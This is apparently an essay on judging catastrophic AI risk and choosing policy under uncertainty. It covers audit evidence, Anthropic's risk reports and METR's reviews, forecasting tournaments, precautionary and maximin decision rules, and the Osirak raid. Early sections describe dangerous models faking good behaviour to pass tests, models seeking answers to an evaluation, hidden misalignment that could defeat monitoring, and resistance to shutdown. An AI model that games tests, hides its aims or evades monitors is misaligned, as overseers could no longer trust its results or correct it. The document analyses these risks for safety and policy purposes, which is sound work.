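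People worried about AI can fairly argue that a dangerous model has a reason to fake good behaviour, while a safe one has no reason to fake bad behaviour. Suppose a test catches 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags one safe model in 1,000. If the probability that a model is dangerous starts at 10%, an alarm raises it to 92% and a clean result lowers it to 9.1%. It is therefore consistent to treat an alarm as strong evidence of danger and a clean result as weak evidence of safety. But people contradict themselves if they say that misbehaviour proves a model is dangerous and good behaviour proves it is hiding something. If both results would raise their estimate of the danger, the estimate was too low before the test, and the test adds nothing.

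Safe models probably trigger more false alarms than that. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, and a model that correctly recognizes a simulation may misbehave because it thinks nothing is at stake. Researchers can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger when they don't know what the model believed about its situation.

Researchers can measure how often a test detects dangerous models by training some models to have hidden faults, mixing them with ordinary ones, and asking auditors who do not know which is which to identify the faulty ones. Based on experience with deliberately adversarial training, Anthropic concludes in its August report only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones.

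### What would lower the estimate

Clean audit results would be stronger evidence if earlier blind audits had a high catch rate, including on models trained to evade them. They would also be stronger evidence if a search of the logs as thorough as Anthropic's in July found that models behave the same way in ordinary use as in tests. It would also be useful if a controlled experiment showed that newer models reliably stop when they come across what looks like a real outside system. Anthropic notes that only the newest of its three models did so, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. The danger would also look more distant if capabilities stopped growing.

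Good scores on published alignment tests should lower the estimate much less. METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on those tests. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

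People who think the danger is small have the same obligation. If the July intrusions did not raise their estimate, they should be able to name an incident that would.

### An outside audit

The closest thing to an independent audit of an AI risk estimate is METR's work on Anthropic. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers may take such words to mean very different probabilities, as Kent found in 1951.

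In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August rating. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

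An auditor of the Iraq estimate would ask how independent the review by Jurkovic and colleagues is. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their agreement that the risk is low therefore partly repeats Anthropic's own evidence. Their criticisms carry more weight because they are based on a document that Anthropic wrote to support its rating.

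In November METR published a second review, with much deeper access, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This verdict was milder than that of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found the February report's conclusion inadequately supported.

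This time the public could see a smaller share of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways. The November reviewers still saw far more than the October reviewers, who had seen little but could publish all of it. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Readers of the public version of the 2002 estimate had the same problem.

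A rating based on models' limited abilities also goes out of date as those abilities improve. The August report covered models up to 15 July, more than three months before the October review appeared. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it would have nearly doubled in that time.

### From present models to future ones

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judges current models low-risk but puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported both views in September 2026. They are compatible because the extinction estimate concerns future models. But almost none of the evidence that current models are low-risk can confirm that estimate, which depends on theory and personal judgement.

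One theoretical argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more resources, so a capable system might resist being switched off even if nobody designed it to. Another is that training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so it can produce models that are good at appearing to perform well. Researchers made both arguments before today's models existed, and the second fits the Hugging Face case, in which models sought the answers to a test that was supposed to measure their skill. That case supports the theory, but taking control of a society would require much more than stealing answers, and no one has yet observed the steps in between.

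Cotra thinks nobody can confidently set an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI might cause a sudden jump in ability.

### What the forecasts found

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports on the most careful attempt to collect forecasts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT appeared, so its forecasts are now dated. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers, as well as superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events over short periods. They made forecasts alone and then argued in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

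| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups' estimates. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show which group to trust. By mid-2025 they knew the answers to 38 of these questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

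Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes similar surprises on other tests of AI ability. These misses are reason to doubt the superforecasters' slow timetable for AI, and perhaps their low estimate of the danger. But people whose short-term forecasts were more accurate did not give clearly higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so the results could not show which group was right about that risk.

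Surveys are less informative, since respondents usually answer quickly and nobody challenges them. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. The median was 10% for the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Although different people answered the two questions, medians this inconsistent are not precise measurements.

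In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a standing panel of experts who regularly make new AI forecasts. The panel should eventually provide a longer record on short-term questions.

### Whether such numbers should count

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not rely on any of these figures. An insurer can estimate a probability from many past cases of the same kind (a reference class), and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics. Extinction by AI has no reference class and no tested theory, so forecasters have to use personal judgement. Such judgement deserves trust when a forecaster has a good record on similar questions, but nobody has a record on extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing these judgements as percentages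 makes speculation look like measurement.

The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the deaths AI has caused so far cannot serve as a reference class, because they reflect today's technology and not future systems.

Even a long forecasting record would be a weak test of small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none occurs. That would happen 37% of the time if 1% is right and 90% of the time if the true figure is 0.1%, so the result is only about 2.5 times as likely under the lower figure. The estimates of the tournament's two groups differed by slightly less than the tenfold gap in this example.

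Defenders of these estimates reply that a government cannot avoid having one. If a safety measure would break even at a 5% chance of catastrophe, a government that goes by expected cost and rejects it has acted as if the chance were lower, even if it never wrote down an estimate. Writing the estimate down at least lets others challenge it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 during a launch that engineers had warned against. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers must work with rough expert judgement when doing nothing is one of the options.

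A second reply is that unreliable estimates could be too low as well as too high. If nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can say that it is negligible, and Narayanan and Kapoor assume a low estimate when they compare it to an alien invasion.

These replies show that probabilities are hard to avoid, but not that the available estimates are reliable. How much their reliability matters depends on the action. At face value, the median estimates of both groups in the tournament justify an action that breaks even at a 0.1% risk, and neither justifies one that breaks even at 10%. If the break-even point is between 0.38% and 3%, the decision depends on which group one believes, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the figures can't justify a choice. They advise preferring policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants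 that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends asking experts for more than a single probability.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An estimate also depends on the reasoning behind it being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A).

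An expert's calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument holds. When that probability is much smaller than the chance that the argument is flawed, most of the total probability of catastrophe can come from the case where the argument fails.

One test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying stars. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a figure that low. By 2022 journals were retracting about 2 in every 1,000 scientific papers, and many flawed papers are never retracted. If the safety argument had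 a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million, the overall risk would be about one in a billion, which is still very small but 10³¹ times Mangano's figure.

The table applies the formula to two invented arguments about AI as well.

| Argument | Its own figure | Chance it is sound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collider is safe | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
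| An AI model is safe | 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 0.59% |
| AI will probably kill everyone | 50% | 30% | 2% | 16% |

In the second row, more than four-fifths of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument has failed. The third row shows that the formula also lowers confident predictions of catastrophe.

AI safety arguments have had real flaws. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an automated filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed. Any estimate made in those months that assumed the filter was fully working was wrong, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

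Adding a second, independent argument greatly reduces the estimated risk. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%, and the overall risk in the second row falls to about 0.15%. Anthropic's August report combines arguments in this way, arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. But a model that was better at hiding than Anthropic believes could defeat both the tests and the monitoring, which would make the chance that both fail closer to 10% than to 1%.

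The least certain entry is the risk that remains if the argument is unsound. If two reviewers agreed on the rest of the second row, but one put this entry at 1% and the other at 30%, their estimates of the overall risk would be 0.19% and 3.1%.

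## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The break-even formula needs a single probability, so a government whose advisers cannot settle on one needs another way to choose.

### A table of losses

Suppose a government has three options and does not know whether advanced AI is harmless or dangerous. The losses below are invented and include the cost of the action itself. An unchecked catastrophe counts as a loss of 100.

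| Option | Loss if AI is harmless | Loss if AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Limited rules | 2 | 60 |
| Moratorium | 10 | 30 |

Limited rules could mean compulsory tests and outside audits. The moratorium prevents more damage but costs five times as much if AI would have been harmless anyway.

If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected losses are:

- 100p for waiting;
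- 2 + 58p for limited rules;
- 10 + 20p for the moratorium.

Waiting has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 5%, limited rules when p is between about 5% and 21%, and the moratorium when p is higher. Two officials who put p at 6% and 20% should therefore support the same policy, even though one estimate is more than three times the other. With these losses, waiting is the best choice at both median forecasts of extinction from the 2022 tournament (0.38% and 3%), while limited rules are the best choice at both medians from the 2023 survey of AI researchers (5% and 10%).

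### Choosing without any probabilities

Under maximin, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses in the table are 100, 60 and 30, so maximin favours the moratorium.

The main objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except each option's worst outcome. If the moratorium cost 29 instead of 10 when AI was harmless, maximin would still favour it, even if the chance that AI was dangerous were one in a million. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that a New Yorker who followed the rule would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Defenders answer that the traveller knows roughly how rare crashes are, and that maximin is only for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that they usually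 add further conditions even so, because maximin can require giving up a large gain to avoid a slightly worse worst case.

Minimax regret gives some weight to such gains. An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss any option would have brought in the same circumstances. The decision-maker picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if AI is harmless | Regret if AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
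|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Limited rules | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Moratorium | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret also favours the moratorium here, but it can give a different answer from maximin. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail. Losing the lake is a harm of 12, and the chemical does a harm of 5 to animals that drink the water. The worst case is 17 with the chemical and 12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. The largest regret is 5 with the chemical and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it counts forgone benefits.

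The trouble with minimax regret is that an option the government rejects can still change its choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes subsidising faster AI development, which would gain 25 if AI is harmless and lose 150 if it is dangerous. The government rejects the subsidy because its largest regret is 120. But the subsidy's possible gain raises the moratorium's regret in the harmless case from 10 to 35, while the largest regret from limited rules stays at 30. The government now prefers limited rules to the moratorium, even though it has learned nothing new about either.

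Another approach is to treat every state as equally likely. In the original table this sets p at 50% and favours the moratorium. If an analyst splits "harmless" into four separate harmless states, p falls to 20% and the choice shifts to limited rules. A rule by the economist Leonid Hurwicz scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. With only two states, the weight on the worst outcome works exactly like p, so choosing that weight amounts to choosing a probability.

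### Using a range of probabilities

Experts who cannot agree on one probability may still agree on a range. *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989), by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, sets out a rule for this case. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected loss under every probability in the range and picks the option whose highest expected loss is lowest.

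The rule fits a common preference that a single probability cannot explain. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whether they are betting on red or black. Someone who thought red less likely than black in the unknown urn should want to bet on black there. People who avoid the unknown urn for both colours seem to be assuming an unfavourable mixture each time.

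In the AI table every option does worse if AI is dangerous, so only the top of the range matters.

| Range for p | Wait | Limited rules | Moratorium | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% to 3% | 3 | 3.7 | 10.6 | Wait |
| 1% to 10% | 10 | 7.8 | 12 | Limited rules |
| 1% to 30% | 30 | 19.4 | 16 | Moratorium |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 60 | 30 | Moratorium |

The last row gives the same result as maximin, and a range containing only one number gives ordinary expected loss.

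The rule's weakness is that whoever sets the top of the range makes the decision. If a committee adds one alarmed expert and the upper limit rises from 10% to 30%, the policy changes from limited rules to a moratorium, even if the expert has little support. The rule can also lead people to refuse free information, because a new fact sometimes widens the range.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes this pessimism about unclear probabilities from an aversion to risk that people may feel even when the probabilities are clear. Better research could relieve a government's pessimism by narrowing the range of probabilities, but someone averse to risk might still want a moratorium afterwards.

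### Leaving out a state

Both tables of losses assume that a moratorium always helps if AI is dangerous. But a moratorium could backfire if careful developers stopped while a careless one carried on in secret and took the lead. The next table adds that possibility as a third state.

| Option | Harmless | Dangerous | Moratorium backfires | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 70 |
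| Limited rules | 2 | 60 | 15 | 60 | 30 |
| Moratorium | 10 | 30 | 110 | 110 | 95 |

Maximin and minimax regret now both favour limited rules, and would even if the chance of a backfire were one in a billion, because neither criterion considers probabilities. Expected loss changes gradually with the chance of a backfire. If there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous, a moratorium has the lowest expected loss until the chance of a backfire reaches about 4%.

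People who reject probabilities therefore still have to argue about which states belong in the table. An opponent of limited rules could add a fourth state, in which weak tests give everyone false confidence and limited rules cost 120. If waiting costs no more than 100 in that state, maximin would favour waiting.

Nobody can be sure the list of possible catastrophes is complete either. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that with frontier AI even the possible events are partly unknown, so analysts tend to plan only for disasters like those of the past. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive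 caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to correct complacency and to reduce fear of stories that require many unlikely steps. Separating the teams is sensible, since people who have spent weeks on a scenario may come to believe it. But underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes, so their figures would have the same weakness as other expert forecasts. The method is better at finding missing rows and columns than at supplying probabilities.

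### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn "better safe than sorry" into policy. West Germany used an early version in its environmental policy in the 1970s, and many international agreements have since included one. Part of its appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, where governments waited for proof of harm and many people died.

The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This rules out a bad argument for waiting but does not help a government choose between limited rules and a moratorium.

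The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, sets out a strong form of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautionary measures even where cause and effect remain unproven, and puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponents. Applied to frontier AI, this could amount to a moratorium. METR found in October 2026 that Anthropic's risk report could not confidently rule out misalignment, so a company required to prove its models safe would probably fail.

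Some writers apply precaution to beliefs instead of actions. The philosopher Hans Jonas recommended giving more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones. Critics object that this would distort people's beliefs about the world over time. American analysts made a similar mistake when they discounted weapons inspections in Iraq that found nothing. It is safer to estimate the danger honestly and apply caution when deciding what to do, so that others can see how much caution was added.

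#### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when maximin is reasonable in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He adapted conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
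4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, choosing the second seems sensible, because the extra $50 is not worth the chance of death.

AI meets the third condition, since human extinction is unacceptable to almost everyone. It partly meets the first, because forecasts exist but nobody has shown that they are reliable. The second is much harder to meet, because people have good reason to care about the gains if AI could cure major diseases or make the world several times richer. A permanent halt would give up those gains, so Gardiner's principle does not clearly support one. A delay of a few months or a compulsory safety test would give up far less and fits the principle better.

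A moratorium might backfire, and if the result could also be unacceptable, maximin no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum. The choice then depends largely on whether the backfire is realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that scholars of the precautionary principle, who agree on little else, all require a threat to be a realistic possibility. One way to judge this is to ask for a mechanism and for evidence that its steps can happen. Anyone who applies that test to AI takeover must also apply it to the harm a moratorium could do.

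*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single rule of precaution, arguing that several separate practices from navigation better match people's intuitions. That may be true of ordinary caution, but a government deciding whether to halt an industry should be able to state its rule in advance.

#### Maximin as an argument for AI regulation

The law professor Matthew Tokson applies maximin directly to AI. His *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that estimates of extinction risk can guide policy. He argues that regulators have long acted on dangers they could not measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change, and that regulating AI early is better than waiting for exact figures.

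Tokson is right that a government need not wait for a precise probability. In the original table, any probability between 5% and 21% leads to the same choice. His use of maximin is less convincing, because he also argues that forecasters can estimate extinction risk by multiplying the probabilities that very capable AI is built, that it is not aligned, and that a weaker species then goes extinct. If those estimates are good enough to use, Gardiner's first condition fails and the government can compare expected losses. If they are not, maximin might require far more than the measure Tokson supported, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on AI developers. Comparing expected losses is a better way to justify that bill.

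### When every option is risky

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong principle gives no direction. Regulation and inaction can both create risks to health or the environment, so a principle that forbids any step that might do serious harm forbids both of them and everything in between. In the three-state table, waiting, limited rules and a moratorium could all lead to large losses, so a government that followed the strong principle consistently could choose none of them.

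Sunstein attributes the principle's appeal to how people perceive risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and think most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect probabilities and overlook the wider effects of regulation. For AI, a vivid story of machines taking over may lead people to overlook the deaths caused by delaying a medical treatment. The same habits can also lead people to underestimate the danger, since someone who uses a helpful chatbot every day may find it hard to imagine a catastrophe.

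Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the principle as a way to shift the burden of proof onto companies. Having to prove that their products are safe pushes them to research the dangers. This approach is good where companies know far more than regulators, as they often do with AI. It works best when a company can realistically pass the test. If no method exists for proving that a model is safe, the requirement bans the model without producing the research.

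Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, proposes a narrower form of precaution, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators facing such risks may do best to use maximin and eliminate the worst scenario. This is close to Gardiner's position and has the same difficulty when the remedy could also cause a catastrophe.

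#### Terrorism and Iraq

Stern and Wiener make much the same criticism of American security policy after 2001. They describe attacking uncertain threats early as the precautionary principle applied to terrorism. President Bush warned that a country waiting for threats to develop fully would "have waited too long". The same year, the European Union's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said that people who smell smoke do not wait for the house to burn down.

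Stern and Wiener observe that the left tends to favour precaution against pollution and oppose it in war, while the right tends to do the opposite. George W. Bush's head of regulatory policy called the precautionary principle a mythical concept, "perhaps like a unicorn".

Stern and Wiener accept that action against an unlikely attack can be justified. A 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill 500,000 people means an expected 5,000 deaths a year. A war in Iraq that removed most of that danger cheaply and safely could have been worthwhile, even if the suspected weapons turned out not to exist. But they doubt that anyone in government carefully compared the danger with the likely costs and new risks of invading.

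Before the invasion of Iraq, the economist William Nordhaus had already estimated that the war could cost the United States between about $100 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade. The administration appeared to expect less than $100 billion, but direct spending alone had passed $150 billion by June 2005. The administration had considered the worst case for Iraq's weapons but close to the best case for the war. Stern and Wiener suggest having an expert White House office review proposed counterterrorism measures, much as one already does for costly health and environmental rules.

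### A legal duty of precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires precaution. If so, governments might have less freedom to choose a decision rule. They hold that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that the human right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must regulate AI because experts generally agree that the risk of extinction from it is above zero, even though nobody knows how large the risk is.

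The argument depends on a disputed premise. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact meaning, and the United States has long denied that any universal version of it exists. A probability above zero is also a very low threshold. Almost any powerful technology could conceivably lead to disaster, so the duty would cover far too much without a test of whether the risk is realistic.

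Even if courts accepted the duty, it would probably require some serious effort to reduce the danger, not a particular policy. A state could reasonably argue that compulsory testing met its obligation and that a moratorium went too far, because people whose lives depend on medical research also have a right to life. The legal argument against doing nothing is therefore much stronger than the one for a moratorium.

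### Catastrophic tails

The loss table assigns an unchecked catastrophe a fixed loss of 100, but nobody knows how bad it would be, and a small chance of something much worse can account for most of the expected loss. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

Weitzman starts from the fact that analysts have to estimate how widely outcomes vary, often from few observations. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a known average and spread, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate the spread from only five observations, that chance rises to about 1 in 490, because the true spread may be much larger than the estimate. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when it has this much probability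 at the extremes.

Weitzman combined fat tails with the common economic assumption that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these conditions, the expected loss is infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost everything to reduce the risk. He called this the dismal theorem, but he did not recommend spending everything. Capping the possible loss makes the expected loss finite, but the result then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to set.

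Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. It assumes that people value consumption in a way that would make them pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, and real people plainly do not behave this way. In his own climate model, disaster required several things to go wrong together, including a failure to cut emissions.

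Weitzman's point about estimating from little data applies strongly to AI because there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. The infinite loss is easier to avoid, for example by putting a large but finite value on each life, as Jones's estimates do. Even when losses are finite, a fat tail can change a decision. If the damage in the original table had a one in ten chance of being ten times as bad, the average damage would nearly double, and the boundaries between the three options would fall from about 5% and 21% to about 2.5% and 11%.

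Nordhaus's optimism that we can correct course is less reassuring for AI than for the climate, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction, and AI develops much faster than the climate warms. But acting against AI can also have a fat tail of catastrophic outcomes, since an air strike on another country's data centres might lead to nuclear war.

### Testing policies against many futures

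Robust decision making is a procedure for improving policies without first agreeing on probabilities. Researchers at RAND, including Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, developed it in the early 2000s. It has four main steps:

1. Write down the goals, the candidate policies, the uncertain facts and a model of how they interact.
2. Run each policy through hundreds or thousands of scenarios that combine different values of the uncertain facts.
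3. Search the results for conditions under which each policy fails.
4. Revise the policies to deal with those failures, then test them again.

Analysts consider probabilities only after they have found the conditions under which a policy fails. If it fails only when, say, secret development is easy and inspectors are weak, they can ask whether that combination is likely enough to worry about. People may find it easier to agree on this than on the overall chance of catastrophe.

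In the three-state table, the moratorium does very badly if it backfires. A government might replace it with a verified halt, which begins only when inspectors are in place and ends if they find large-scale cheating. Suppose its loss is 12 if AI is harmless and 35 in each of the other two states. Its worst loss is then 35 and its largest regret is 20, so maximin and minimax regret both rank it above limited rules. Even with no chance of a backfire, however, its expected loss is lower than that of limited rules only if the chance that AI is dangerous is above about 29%. The threshold for the plain moratorium in the original table was only 21%. The verified halt's threshold is higher because its safeguards add to the loss even when the moratorium would not have backfired.

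In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use ideas from robust decision making to plan how governments would respond to an AI emergency. They object to the usual practice of ranking threats by likelihood and impact and preparing for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a virus spread by people without symptoms, as Covid-19 was. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which could exclude many dangers from advanced AI.

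Mengesha and colleagues instead ask what abilities a government would need across many different crises. They consider loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. Within each group, they vary three features, such as whether the harm is intentional, to produce eight scenarios. This makes their selection easier to criticise than a list based only on officials' fears. Twelve of the 15 scenarios the United States once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the abilities it developed.

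The team then rated government abilities, such as containing a model already in use, for each scenario. The ratings covered whether an ability would apply, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work, and how much harm it would do to others. The team compared five rules for setting priorities. One favoured abilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious harm, and another was based only on the worst scenarios.

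The abilities to mobilise government institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. A government could start improving both before its advisers agreed on how likely each crisis was. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities decisive enough to stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models met it in 32%.

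These results are preliminary. The team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 abilities on its list, with at most two ratings for each. All five rules used the same ratings, so an error in them could affect every ranking. Counting scenarios equally also gives a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a likely one.

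## Counting the harm that preventive action does

A government has to estimate H, the expected harm from the action itself, whichever decision rule it uses. People who favour an action tend to study the danger closely but give little attention to H. Some side effects also increase the original danger, for example by making an enemy more determined. In the break-even formula, this lowers r, the share of the danger that the action removes, and r can fall below zero.

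### The Osirak raid

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. The immediate harm was far smaller than the harm a nuclear attack on Israel would have done.

Many officials came to believe the raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor proved that a small preventive strike could work. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, cites an estimate by the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak that it delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett makes the best argument for this view. He argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved so difficult that it still had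 no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War began. A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), also called the raid a significant setback, because it removed Iraq's quickest ways of getting material for a bomb.

Tamsett assumes that Osirak could have supplied a bomb. The CIA thought the reactor could make about 1 kg of plutonium a year, the Iraqis 2 kg, the French 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg. Iraq would also have had to deceive the French technicians who worked there every day. Reiter reports that making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. Making that much plutonium would also have used much more fuel than research did, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped deliveries.

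Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to reassess the raid and found that it forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also triggered a new, secret weapons programme. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* quotes her description of Iraq's earlier effort as "directionless and disorganized". One of its leading physicists, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was under arrest at the time of the raid, and Saddam Hussein put him back to work in September 1981. Iraq set up a secret programme that month with its own staff, ample money and a clear mandate, according to a passage by Braut-Hegghammer that Hasan (2012) quotes in *Iran Watch*.

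Reiter says the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The journalist Bob Woodward put the later workforce at 5,000. These figures are rough. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from former insiders, and other Iraqis accused one of them, Khidhir Hamza, of lying or exaggerating. Hamza's memoir is also the source for a claim that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. If he did, the raid expanded a weapons effort instead of starting one.

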